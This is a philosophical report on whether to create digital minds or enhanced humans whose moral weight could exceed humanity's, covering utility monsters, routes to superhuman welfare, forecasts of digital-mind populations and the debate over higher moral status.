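# Should we create beings whose moral weight could exceed ours?

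## The question and the terms it needs

A utility monster is an imaginary being that gets far more happiness out of any resource than anyone else would. Robert Nozick (1974) raised it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the greatest possible total of well-being. His monsters get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Because each sacrifice raises the total, utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give such a monster everything they have, including their lives. Nozick thought this result so unacceptable that it counted against the theory.

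His monster already exists, so the only question is how to treat it. Since about 2010, philosophers have also discussed a case in which the monster does not yet exist and people must decide whether to create it. The candidates are radically enhanced humans and digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware and whose interests matter, or may matter, for their own sake.

It matters a good deal whether the monster already exists, because refusing to feed an existing monster leaves somebody hungry, while declining to create one does not. But if the monster's life would be wonderful, declining means that a wonderful life never happens, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss. In the paragraph after he introduces the monster, Nozick observed that maximising total happiness requires people to keep adding new persons as long as each one's happiness is positive and makes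 up for whatever the others lose by the newcomer's presence. A utilitarian who would feed the monster should therefore also be willing to create it.

A utility monster can also be a population. Derek Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, objected that for one being's gains to exceed all of humanity's losses, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours. Nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, and he did not think an unimaginable case was a fair test of a moral principle. But he pointed out that an enormous population whose members each have a life barely worth living is another utility monster, and one that is easy to imagine because it requires only a large number of people. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computing could one day produce both kinds of monster, since digital minds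 could be copied cheaply and could do better than ours with the same resources.

### Patients, status, welfare and weight

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs at most its owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses "moral status" to mean mattering in this way at all. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean how much, or in what way, a being's interests count because of the kind of being it is. Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, takes the same distinction from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who says that a being has "moral standing" if it counts in its own right and uses "status" only to compare beings that have standing. Many people think that a mouse and a human are both moral patients and that the human has the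 higher status. It is disputed whether any being could have a higher status than a human.

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. On hedonist accounts, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. On preference accounts, it consists of getting what one wants, and on objective-list accounts, it includes such things as knowledge and friendship, whether or not one enjoys them. The choice of account affects which beings have any welfare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility of digital minds that lack many conscious experiences but have strong desires. A mind with desires but no feelings could have welfare on a preference account but not on a hedonist one.

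Moral weight is the strength of a being's claims, given both the size of its interests and its moral status. It depends on what the being stands to gain or lose, which is different from how well off it is. A blissful creature that would gain nothing from an extra acre of land has no great claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom coin two terms for beings whose moral weight exceeds a human's. A super-beneficiary turns resources into its own welfare with superhuman efficiency. A super-patient has higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more than a human's interests of the same size. Bioethicists use the word post-person for much the same thing, usually with enhanced humans in mind.

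The collective moral weight of a population depends on how many members it has as well as on how weighty each one is. Suppose that a power station can supply either a hundred humans or some new population, and that each human would lose one unit of welfare by going without. Give a human a status of 1, and multiply the number of members by what each stands to lose and then by status:

| Who goes without power | Members | Welfare each would lose | Status | Collective moral weight |
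|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| A larger population | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Super-beneficiaries | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Super-patients | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A mixed case | 200 | 2.5 | 2 | 1,000 |

Each of the new populations outweighs the humans ten to one. The mixed population is only twice as large as the human one, and none of its advantages is very large, but they multiply to give the same ratio.

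The arithmetic assumes that claims add up across individuals, as utilitarians believe and many of their critics do not. It also assumes that status works as a multiplier. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the philosopher Shelly Kagan holds something close to this, since he would weight a given amount of suffering by the status of the one who suffers. But status might work differently. Nozick sketched a scale on which it is wrong to sacrifice top-ranked beings for anyone, but permissible to sacrifice middle-ranked beings for those above them, though never for their equals. He suggested that human beings might belong to the middle rank without knowing it, because they have never met anything higher. If he was right, a single higher being could have a claim that no number of humans could match, and a table like the one above would not help us calculate it.

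Even counting the members of a digital population is harder than it looks. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out that the same hardware and software may serve many roles at once, which can make it difficult to say where one digital moral patient stops and the next begins. One can avoid counting individuals by comparing the whole population with humans. Caviola and Saad (2025) did this in *Futures with Digital Minds*, where they asked experts how many years after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the "collective welfare capacity" of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Capacity is not the same as welfare, since a population with an enormous capacity could still be miserable.

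### Three separate questions

With these terms in place, "should we create them?" turns out to contain more than one question:

- Would the world be better if the new population existed?
- Are we obliged to create it, or permitted to, or neither?
- What would we owe it once it existed?

People who agree on the first of these can disagree on the second. Parfit says that when he calls one outcome worse than another, he does not mean "morally worse" in the sense that applies to agents and their acts. It is worse if more people die young, even when an earthquake kills them and nobody has done anything wrong. Somebody might likewise think that a billion happy digital minds would improve the world but deny that anyone has a duty to make them. Most people think about parenthood this way. A happy child may well be a good addition to the world, but a couple who decide against having one have not failed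 in a duty.

The parental case also shows that whether to create a being is a separate question from how to treat it once it exists. Parents who had no obligation to have a child have many obligations to the child once it is born. Shulman and Bostrom likewise ask first how to regard the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries, and then how to respond if they already exist. The two answers can differ greatly under a single moral theory. If morality concerns only people who exist, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, but once they exist, morality covers them like everyone else.

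A being's moral status does not by itself determine what others owe it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives the example of a life-saving treatment that should perhaps go to a younger patient rather than an older one of equal moral status, because the younger patient will benefit more. Parents also owe their own children things they do not owe other children of equal status. The makers of a digital mind may have similar special obligations to it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that both society and the makers are obliged to consider the welfare of the artificial minds they create, if those minds meet the threshold for moral status.

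### The case against creation

The case against creating such beings starts from what we would owe them later and argues back to what we should do now. In outline it goes like this:

1. It is possible to create beings whose moral weight, singly or together, exceeds that of humanity.
2. Once such beings exist, their claims outweigh ours.
3. Meeting those claims would cost humans dearly.
4. We have no duty to create such beings, or only a duty that other considerations can outweigh.
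5. So we should not create them.

Agar's version of this problem concerns higher moral status. He describes post-persons as "especially morally needy beings", whose needs we avoid creating by not creating them. Shulman and Bostrom's version concerns welfare. Once super-beneficiaries existed, they would have a dominant claim to scarce resources, and humans might have to hand over everything.

Non-utilitarians also have reason to worry about harm to humans, because it could come from applying rules that most people already accept, without anyone committing a crime. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen to a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every resident, if digital minds qualified for it and multiplied quickly. If the state paid everyone the same amount, the payment would fall towards what a digital mind needs to live on, which is less than a human needs. If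 it divided the money to give equal benefits, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind in preference to a day for a human. Voting raises a similar problem, since a large enough majority of digital minds would control the tax system and property law.

For this reason the argument is also distinct from the worry that powerful new beings would turn on us. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), a reply to Agar, Thomas Douglas notes that Agar assumes post-persons would treat ordinary people only in morally justified ways. The problem is supposed to arise even if the new beings behave perfectly, because they would be entitled to so much of what they asked for.

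If we have no duty to create these beings, we may refrain from creating them, but it does not follow that we should. That conclusion also requires that the loss to humans be a reason against creation and that no reason in favor be strong enough to defeat it. Some philosophers believe there is a very strong reason in favor. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people who place great value on creating good new lives would find a future full of super-beneficiaries immensely attractive, and would count the failure to bring it about as an existential catastrophe, one that drastically curtails the value of the future. For those people, the superhuman welfare that gives these beings such strong moral claims is also the main reason to create them.

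### Four sources of aversion

Even before examining any premises, many people feel reluctant to create beings whose moral weight could exceed ours. This reluctance can have several sources, and to separate them it helps to imagine a colony of digital minds on a planet so remote that humans will never trade with it, support it or hear from it again.

Some people fear that the newcomers would take resources, votes or protection that humans now have. Douglas finds a less obvious loss in Agar's argument and calls it a "meta-harm", the harm of becoming more liable to permissible harm. It is normally wrong to use a person in a lethal medical experiment for the benefit of other persons. If it became permissible to do so for the benefit of post-persons, every ordinary person would be less secure, including those never chosen for an experiment. The remote colony threatens none of these losses, so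 someone who worried only about losing out would not object to it.

Someone loyal to humanity may mind if most of the thinking and living in the universe passes to beings of another kind, even if she expects to lose nothing herself. The colony of such beings may trouble her as much as having them as neighbours would. Shulman and Bostrom mention theories on which a community or a species is entitled to favour its own members over outsiders who deserve just as much and have the same moral status. Philosophers call this partiality. States practise something like it when they are more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners.

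Others doubt that new lives add any value. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." Someone can agree with him without being hostile to digital minds or partial to humanity. She sees no reason to found the colony, however happy the colonists would be, so even a modest loss to existing people may be enough for her to decide against it.

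The last fear is that the new lives will be bad. The numbered argument leaves this out, since all the harms in it fall on humans. The colony's remoteness doesn't help either, because nobody would be there to step in if things went wrong. Shulman and Bostrom describe how ordinary software practice, applied to digital minds, could lead owners to delete vast numbers of them after very short lives to run newer versions on the same machines. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman warn against outcomes analogous to factory farming. They add that people should try not to create a mind whose life will probably be miserable, even if the mind approves of its own creation, since its makers might have engineered that approval.

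## How a new population could come to outweigh humanity

The case against creation works only if new beings could outweigh humanity. Shulman and Bostrom defend that possibility by listing nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than humans do out of the same resources. They rely on the length of the list, since only one of the ways has to work. But all nine assume that a computer can be a moral patient, so they all fail if no computer can be one. If digital minds could have welfare, at least one item on the list applies under each major theory of what welfare is.

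### Nine routes to superhuman welfare

Fast reproduction is the route that requires the fewest assumptions. People can copy software exactly and almost instantly if they have hardware to run it on, and manufacturers will keep making hardware as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs. A population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. This route works on any theory of welfare, because it increases total welfare by adding beings who have it. Fast copying could also strengthen each mind's claim to resources. If dying young is a great deprivation for a being that could have lived long, minds that their owners delete to make room for newer versions have an unusually strong claim to the resources that would keep them running.

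Cost of living also matters on almost any theory. Shulman and Bostrom expect computing hardware to become much cheaper than feeding and housing a human, and digital minds would not suffer from disease, pollution or ageing. They imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that they offer little evidence for this beyond the falling price of hardware. The chips of 2025 had no energy advantage over the human body. One that does roughly as many operations per second as a brain, by an estimate discussed below, draws 700 watts, while a human body runs on about 100. But *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* reports that chips' energy efficiency is improving by around 40% a year, which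 would close a sevenfold gap in about six years. Humans also use energy for heating and transport, which the 100 watts leaves out.

The third route is subjective speed. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, given enough hardware. Such a mind could experience a thousand years in one calendar year, which would add to its moral weight if what counts is how long a life feels. A respondent to *Futures with Digital Minds* raised the possibility that clock time is what counts, in which case speed would add nothing. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, so the same hardware would produce about as many subjective years running one fast mind as several slow ones. But speeding up one mind lets a single individual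 keep benefiting. A rich human soon runs out of ways to turn money into a better life, while a digital mind could go on buying subjective years at nearly the same price. Because that mind already exists, people who see no value in adding new lives may still count the extra years as a benefit.

Two routes depend on pleasure being at least part of welfare. Humans evolved to feel pleasure and pain because these feelings led our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but our pleasure is limited. We enjoy food less when we aren't hungry, and we get bored of most pleasures when they are repeated. Engineers could leave these limits out of a digital mind, so that it spent far more of its time in the pleasant part of the range that humans already know. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. Humans might alter themselves in this way too, but brain surgery is expensive, and an extensive enough change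 might destroy the original person.

Hedonic range is how good a being's best moments can be. A few moments in a fire could end an animal's chance of having more offspring, whereas no single meal or mating could add as much to its reproductive success in the same time. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designer free of that pressure might build a mind whose pleasures were at least as intense as the worst human pains.

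Mathers has doubts about both. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and do nothing else. A hedonist could still call it a super-beneficiary, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods would not. As for range, he suspects that every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum intensity, because it is hard to say what would make one being's pleasure more intense than another's. A commenter replied that one being's worst suffering might be twenty times as intense as its greatest pleasure and another's forty times, so no common scale could make both their greatest pleasures and their worst suffering equal. Mathers conceded that the simple version of his proposal probably fails for this reason. The commenter also suggested that the comparison could be made meaningful by copying a human brain digitally, then changing the copy in steps that each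 make its experiences more intense. But even that might show only that one experience is more intense than another, not by how much.

If welfare consists of getting what one wants, a designer can make the wants easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a certain red button at least once. Satisfying such wants would take almost no resources. If a preference is whatever best explains a system's goal-directed behaviour, we also would not have to settle whether the mind is conscious. Many philosophers would say that such odd wants don't count, or count only if the mind endorses having them. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a designer could give it ordinary wants, such as love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

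The other preference route, having stronger wants than humans, is the weakest of the nine. Economists represent an agent's preferences with numbers called utilities, chosen so that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Multiplying all the numbers by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so their size doesn't measure how strongly one agent wants something compared with another. We could put everyone on a common scale by giving each agent's preferences equal weight, for instance by setting its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But then nobody could have superhumanly strong preferences, and a digital thermostat's preferences would count as much as a person's. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that psychological complexity or emotional tone might determine the weights instead. Mathers observes that this gives hardly any reason to think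 digital minds would want things more strongly than we do.

If welfare consists of goods such as knowledge, virtue, friendship and achievement, as some objective-list theories hold, digital minds could have more of it than we do. A superintelligent machine could know more than any human, and one with perfect moral motivation from the start would never do wrong. Shulman and Bostrom break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, and suppose that a digital mind could sustain more and deeper friendships for longer. They also borrow the view that the best achievements are hard goals reached through elaborate plans, and imagine digital "super-achievers" whose motivation never flags. Mathers asks whether a mind that excelled at one of these goods would have much of the others, which is a fair worry if balance is part of a good life. On Aristotle's view, welfare is instead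 the exercise of a being's characteristic capacities. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could at least equal us in this, but find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

The ninth route is the size of the mind, and it does not depend on a particular theory of welfare. Suppose that a mind that costs *c* to build and run has welfare *w*(*c*). A budget *B* buys *B*/*c* such minds, so total welfare is *B* × *w*(*c*)/*c*. This total is greatest with vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than cost, and with a few giant minds if welfare grows faster. Human-sized minds would be best only if *w*(*c*)/*c* happened to peak at the cost of a human-sized mind, which Shulman and Bostrom find unlikely. They allow that this would be less surprising if we defined welfare by reference to human experience.

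They add that our structure would probably not be ideal even if our size were. Much of the human cortex processes high-resolution vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. A designer who wanted awareness could leave that machinery out. These are good reasons to expect some improvement on the human design, but we can't infer from them how large it would be. If *w*(*c*)/*c* is nearly flat around the human scale, changing the size of minds would gain very little.

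### One extraordinary mind or many ordinary ones

Reproductive capacity is first on Shulman and Bostrom's list, and Mathers's most important objection is that it does not belong there, because only an individual can be a super-beneficiary. That digital minds could multiply quickly is no evidence that any one of them uses resources better than a human does, or that digital minds as a group get more welfare from each unit of resources than humans as a group. It shows only that a large enough population would produce more welfare in total, even if satisfying each member took as many resources as satisfying a human. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may have put the passage in the wrong part of the paper. Their abstract does separate the collective benefits of mass-produced minds from the claims of extraordinary individuals.

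The distinction matters because the collective claim requires much weaker assumptions. To outweigh eight billion humans, a single being would need more than eight billion times as much at stake as one human, a life Parfit thought nobody could imagine. Nine billion digital minds could outweigh humanity if each had ordinary human pleasures and moral status. So even someone who finds super-beneficiaries incoherent, or who denies that any being could have higher moral status than a person, still has to consider the size of a new population.

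The two kinds of outweighing also trouble different people. Philosophers who refuse to add up claims across individuals would not treat nine billion ordinary minds as a single overwhelming claimant, but they might treat one super-beneficiary that way. The two kinds also need different remedies. A limit on copying would restrict the size of a population but not the design of its members, and a rule against building super-beneficiaries would still let people run billions of ordinary minds.

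Most experts who have considered this seem to expect digital minds to have ordinary capacities for welfare, at least at first. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind is created. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some doubted that developers would have any commercial reason to build such minds, since many small, cheap ones would be more useful. Others replied that even a few could account for nearly all welfare.

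### How many minds, and how soon

In May 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *The stakes of AI moral status*, compared the computing power of the world's AI chips with that of human brains. He used his earlier estimate that a brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations, or simple sums, per second, which is about the peak speed of an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. The research group Epoch estimated that Nvidia's installed chips then amounted to about four million H100s, which would have the computing power of about four million brains, or half the population of New York City. That total was growing 2.3-fold a year, and at that rate it would match all eight billion human brains around 2035. Carlsmith thinks such growth may well be unsustainable and offers the date only as a rough guide. The date also refers only to computing power, most of which may go to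 systems that have no welfare.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and a few professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle. The median estimates of the chance that someone would have created one were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

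One survey asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040, and to estimate how long digital minds would then take to match the collective welfare capacity of different numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. On these figures, digital minds would overtake humanity between five and ten years after the first one appeared. Respondents expected fast growth because an organisation that can afford to train such a system will probably have enough hardware to run thousands or millions of copies.

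Respondents disagreed much more than the medians suggest. Even without those who answered "never", the average estimate was 89 years for a billion humans and almost 500 for a trillion. The median digital minds researcher gave about a 50% chance that digital minds would exist by 2040, while the median professional forecaster gave 15%, though only seven forecasters took part. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds likely or important. Respondents also suggested that growth might be limited by human aversion to creating a population whose moral weight exceeded their own. The forecast could therefore turn out to be wrong if the case against creation persuaded enough people.

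Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities published the most detailed count, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, in January 2026. He counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they are moral patients. His first method starts from demand. For each product that might contain such minds, including virtual friends, tutors, game characters, robot pets and artificial researchers, he estimates how many customers it could have and how quickly they would adopt it. The median estimates add up to 4.8 million minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The averages are much higher, at 265 million, 2.5 billion and 12 billion, because of unlikely scenarios in which companies run enormous numbers of digital workers or simulated people.

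Shiller's second method estimates the supply of computing power for digital minds. He projects the total computing power of the world's AI chips, assumes that some fraction of it runs digital minds, and divides that by the amount one mind needs. His moderate scenario for 2035 has about as much computing power as 7.5 billion human brains, close to Carlsmith's projection. But Shiller thinks digital minds will most likely get between 0.001% and 0.1% of it, which would be enough for 75,000 to 7.5 million minds the size of a human brain.

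The survey's figure of a trillion humans' worth of welfare capacity within ten years of the first digital mind is very different from Shiller's figure of 1.3 billion minds in 2050. The survey question was based on the premise that digital minds arrive early, which also suggests that they are easy to make. Shiller assumes that people will build them mainly to serve human wants, which limits demand because each person needs only so many virtual friends. His lower numbers would be far too low if digital minds became the best way to do research or run companies, since demand for such work has no obvious limit.

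### From a head count to a collective weight

To turn any of these counts into a moral weight, we multiply as in the power-station example, then multiply by the probability that the minds are moral patients. We use welfare capacity, set at 1 for a human, to represent how much each mind could gain or lose, and we assume that every mind has the same moral status as a human.

The probability is the hardest number to choose. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad estimates a chance of about 70% that AI moral patients are possible. One of his reasons is that human experience seems to vary with how the brain is organised rather than with its biological details. Another is that if consciousness needed one specific biological ingredient, it would be a remarkable coincidence that evolution produced it. The chance that the particular systems in Shiller's count are moral patients must be lower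 than the chance that such systems are possible. Suppose it is half as high, or 35%.

With Shiller's median of 253 million minds in 2035, the expected collective weight is 253 million × 1 × 0.35, or about 89 million humans' worth, roughly one per cent of humanity's total. Matching eight billion humans in expectation would take about 23 billion such minds, slightly more than Shiller's high estimate for that year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

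| Assumption | Minds | Welfare capacity of each | Probability | Expected weight, in humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 253 million | 1 | 0.35 | 89 million |
| Shiller's average in place of his median | 2.5 billion | 1 | 0.35 | 880 million |
| Each mind has 1,000 times a human's capacity | 253 million | 1,000 | 0.35 | 89 billion |
| Each mind runs for six hours a week | 253 million | 0.036 | 0.35 | 3.2 million |
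| Every hundred copies count as one being | 2.5 million | 1 | 0.35 | 890,000 |
| Welfare is proportional to computing power, and each mind is a small language model | 253 million | 0.0014 | 0.35 | 120,000 |

Only the super-beneficiaries outweigh humanity, and the largest result is more than 700,000 times the smallest. An expected weight also need not be a likely one. If the systems in the count are all alike, probably either all or none of them are moral patients, so 89 million is the average of a 35% chance of 253 million and a 65% chance of zero.

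The six hours a week are Shiller's estimate of how long a virtual friend is active, since it has no obvious reason to be active when nobody is talking to it. The row for copies comes from another of his examples, in which one model on one cluster of chips holds conversations for a hundred virtual friends. He counts a hundred minds, one for each relationship. Someone who thinks the model is the real individual would count one, and the expected weight would be a hundred times smaller.

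But it's not obvious that the weight should fall so far. Shulman and Bostrom leave it open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. The answer matters a great deal for votes or a basic income, which go to persons, but welfare may not depend on the number of persons. If one person had two separate streams of painful experience at once, it would be strange to say that stopping one of them did no good. The hundred friends are also having different conversations, so their experiences, if they have any, are not duplicates. And if all the copies did make up a single mind, that mind might have far more than a human's capacity. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents said of a whole data centre having one experience that "it might be quite an important internal experience".

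Caviola and Saad looked for a criterion for telling one digital mind from another but found no suitable one. They left such a criterion out of the survey because they judged that most answers would not depend on it much. That is defensible for collective welfare capacity, since dividing the same activity into more or fewer minds need not change the total, but a head count like Shiller's depends much more on how minds are told apart.

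Computing power is an even less reliable guide. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any figure for a brain is a rough conversion, and it is unclear how much of the brain to include. The cerebellum contains a large share of our neurons but contributes little to having a mind, and people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can live normally. Shiller thinks the part that matters might need only a tenth or a hundredth of the usual estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. There is no single correct figure for a chip either. Nvidia's newer chips do about eight times as many operations per second on very low-precision numbers as on more precise ones, so the same hardware could count as one brain or eight, depending on the precision used.

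The unit used to count digital minds can affect estimates of their population more than any other assumption. Shiller's moderate scenario for 2035 gives digital minds 0.01 per cent of computing power. That could support 745,000 minds if each needs as much as a human brain, or 532 million if each needs only as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta. The larger population would have more moral weight if each small model mattered as much as a person. But if welfare is proportional to computing power, each small model has about a seven-hundredth of a human's capacity, and the two populations have the same collective weight. Their weight then depends on how much of the world's computing power runs moral patients, not on how many minds share it. If welfare is not proportional to computing power, Carlsmith's date of around 2035 for when chips might match brains in operations per second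 cannot be used to estimate when digital minds might match humanity in moral weight.

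## Whether a being can have higher moral status than a person

If a being could have higher moral status than a human, a small population of such beings could outweigh humanity. Shiller's median estimate for 2035 is 253 million digital minds. If each had a hundred times human status, together they would slightly outweigh eight billion people, even if they enjoyed life no more than we do and had only a 35% chance of being moral patients.

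Suppose a human and another patient have the same headache and only one tablet is left. If the other patient is a super-beneficiary, it has the better claim only if the tablet would help it more. A post-person would have the better claim even if the tablet would help both patients equally, because its relief would count for more. Philosophers disagree about whether any being could have this higher moral status. They have mostly debated the question for enhanced people, but their arguments depend on mental capacities and so apply to any mind that has them.

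### Buchanan's threshold

Allen Buchanan, in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that there is any status above that of a person. By a person he means, roughly following Kant, a being that can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer for its own conduct. He treats this capacity as a threshold. Once a being has it, how well it reasons makes no further difference to its status, which explains why people of very different intelligence and self-control are moral equals. In a passage that Agar quotes, Buchanan says that increasing a person's capacity for practical reasoning would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status". Voting age is a similar threshold, since everyone above it gets one vote, however old they are.

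Buchanan later explained why this threshold matters so much. If a being can respond to reasons, we have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, we need a special justification for coercing it, and we can hold it responsible for what it does. He finds it hard to see how any greater degree of the same capacity could make a comparably important moral difference. He grants that this might be a failure of imagination, but he won't be convinced until somebody describes a higher threshold.

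David DeGrazia imagines a population of "post-persons" in the year 2145, descended from humans through careful genetic modification. They typically learn ten to twelve languages, hardly ever suffer from weakness of will, and are impartial whenever morality requires it. Compared with them, ordinary people are "haphazard moral agents". DeGrazia points out that accountability comes in degrees. We expect a trained dog to come when we call it and a small child not to hit other children, though neither is a moral agent in the full sense. If the gap in accountability between animals and us justifies our higher status, a similarly vast gap between us and post-persons could give them about as much reason to rank themselves above us.

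Buchanan replied with a dilemma. If status rises with every increase in accountability, ordinary people already differ in status, which hardly anyone will accept. If it rises only at a second threshold, DeGrazia has to say where that threshold is, and he hasn't. In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), his answer to his critics, DeGrazia acknowledges that Buchanan remained doubtful.

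The second half of the dilemma seems too demanding. Nobody can say exactly when a growing child becomes a person either, and we don't conclude that there are no persons. But DeGrazia's story lacks a reason to think that being a much more reliable moral agent changes a being's status. Buchanan can point to what changes when a being becomes able to respond to reasons, but DeGrazia has no equally clear change to point to in 2145.

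### Agar's inductive argument

Agar accepts that personhood is a threshold but denies that it has to be the last one. He borrows Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities changes a being's status, while beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it but larger ones might. Agar's example of a weak threshold is a language school that sorts students by a test. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal in how much they know, but a student who improves enough belongs in the advanced class. If a moderate improvement is anything within the range of existing persons, all existing persons are equal in status on either kind of threshold, so their equality gives us no reason to prefer the strong kind.

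That makes a higher status possible, but Agar also wants to show that it is likely. The abilities that make up practical reasoning have no known upper limit. They are like mathematical ability, since there is always more mathematics to discover, and unlike knowledge of English, which someone could in principle perfect. A rock has no moral status, a sentient animal such as a sheep has some, and a person has more. If the minds and objects we already know about have three different statuses, Agar thinks it unlikely that the vast range of possible minds above ours contains no fourth. He calls the argument moderately strong and compares it with the case for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, which extrapolates from one inhabited planet, while his argument extrapolates from three statuses.

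But the series from rock to sheep to person gives him fewer observations than it seems to. A rock is not a moral patient, so he has only one case of one kind of moral patient outranking another, that of persons over sentient animals. Each step in the series also adds a new kind of claim, first because sheep can suffer and then because persons can demand reasons. Being better at giving reasons does not obviously add another. It also doesn't help much that practical reasoning can improve without limit, since age has no fixed limit either, and nobody gets a second vote for being older. The argument doesn't make a status above persons probable, but it does give us some reason for modesty, because nobody who had met only sheep would have guessed that there could be creatures with a right to vote.

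Agar offers an explanation for why nobody can describe this fourth status. He argues that if we really understood the kind of reasoning that makes something a post-person, we could do it, at least haltingly, and so would be post-persons ourselves. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of arithmetic. Someone who really understands the theorem can work through the main steps of the proof, not just repeat the conclusion. In *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* (2012), he applies the same idea to DeGrazia's story, predicting that such descriptions will fail to show mere persons why the enhanced beings have a higher status. He blames this on the audience, not the descriptions.

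This does help Agar against Buchanan, who wanted a description of higher statuses before he would take them seriously. If Agar is right, we couldn't describe them adequately even if they existed. But he admits that our inability to describe them is also compatible with there being none. So the explanation only removes an objection, and all the positive evidence has to come from the induction.

It also weakens the induction. We believe that persons outrank sheep largely because we can see what difference the ability to reason makes. If the next step up depends on something we cannot grasp, it is less like the steps we know, so we have less reason to extrapolate from them. The explanation may also be too strong as Agar states it. People who can't prove Gödel's theorem can still clearly state the criterion "can prove Gödel's theorem." We might instead be unable to see why some superhuman ability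 should matter morally, which is closer to what Agar argues in his reply to DeGrazia.

Agar answers that we should defer to beings who reason better than we do, provided they are sincere. He finds it absurd that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians tell him so. Those mathematicians exist, however, and can show him a proof. No post-persons exist, so we would be deferring to Agar's prediction of their verdict. DeGrazia imagines his post-persons disagreeing about this question. Some claim a higher status, some think all persons are equal, and others think all sentient beings are. Superior intelligence might eventually settle the matter, but we don't know which way.

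Improving a capacity does not necessarily raise moral status. A surgeon with steadier hands or a chess player with a better memory does not count for more as a result. Even people who accept that enhancement could raise status have trouble saying which improvements would do so. Ron Sandler, in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, thinks that raising human status is possible in principle, because technology could give chimpanzees the capacities on which human rights rest and nothing exempts our own species from similar changes. But it is not obvious to him which new capacities would raise our status. He tentatively suggests much greater empathy or freedom from physical vulnerability. If moral status is based on vulnerability, however, freedom from it would lower our status.

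### Multiplying interests, or only comparing them

On Shelly Kagan's account, a being's moral status multiplies the weight of its interests. Suppose a person has a status of 1 and a post-person has a status of 5, and a single dose of a drug would spare either the person 12 units of pain or the post-person 4. The person's claim weighs 12 × 1 = 12 and the post-person's weighs 4 × 5 = 20, so the drug goes to the post-person, who gets a third as much relief from it. If the same dose could instead spare two people 12 units each, their combined claim would weigh 24 and they would get it.

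The multiplier account differs from Buchanan's, in which persons have a special protection that other beings' interests do not easily override. In the multiplier account, status only makes a claim heavier, so enough lighter claims can always outweigh it. A multiplier also has no built-in maximum. But we still need an argument like Agar's or DeGrazia's to show whether any being would have a status of 5, and what it would have to be like to deserve that status.

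DeGrazia himself leans towards giving up levels of status. On his interests model, all sentient beings have equal moral status, and we may treat them differently only because their interests, capacities or circumstances differ. In the example above, the person would get the drug, because 12 units of relief are more than 4.

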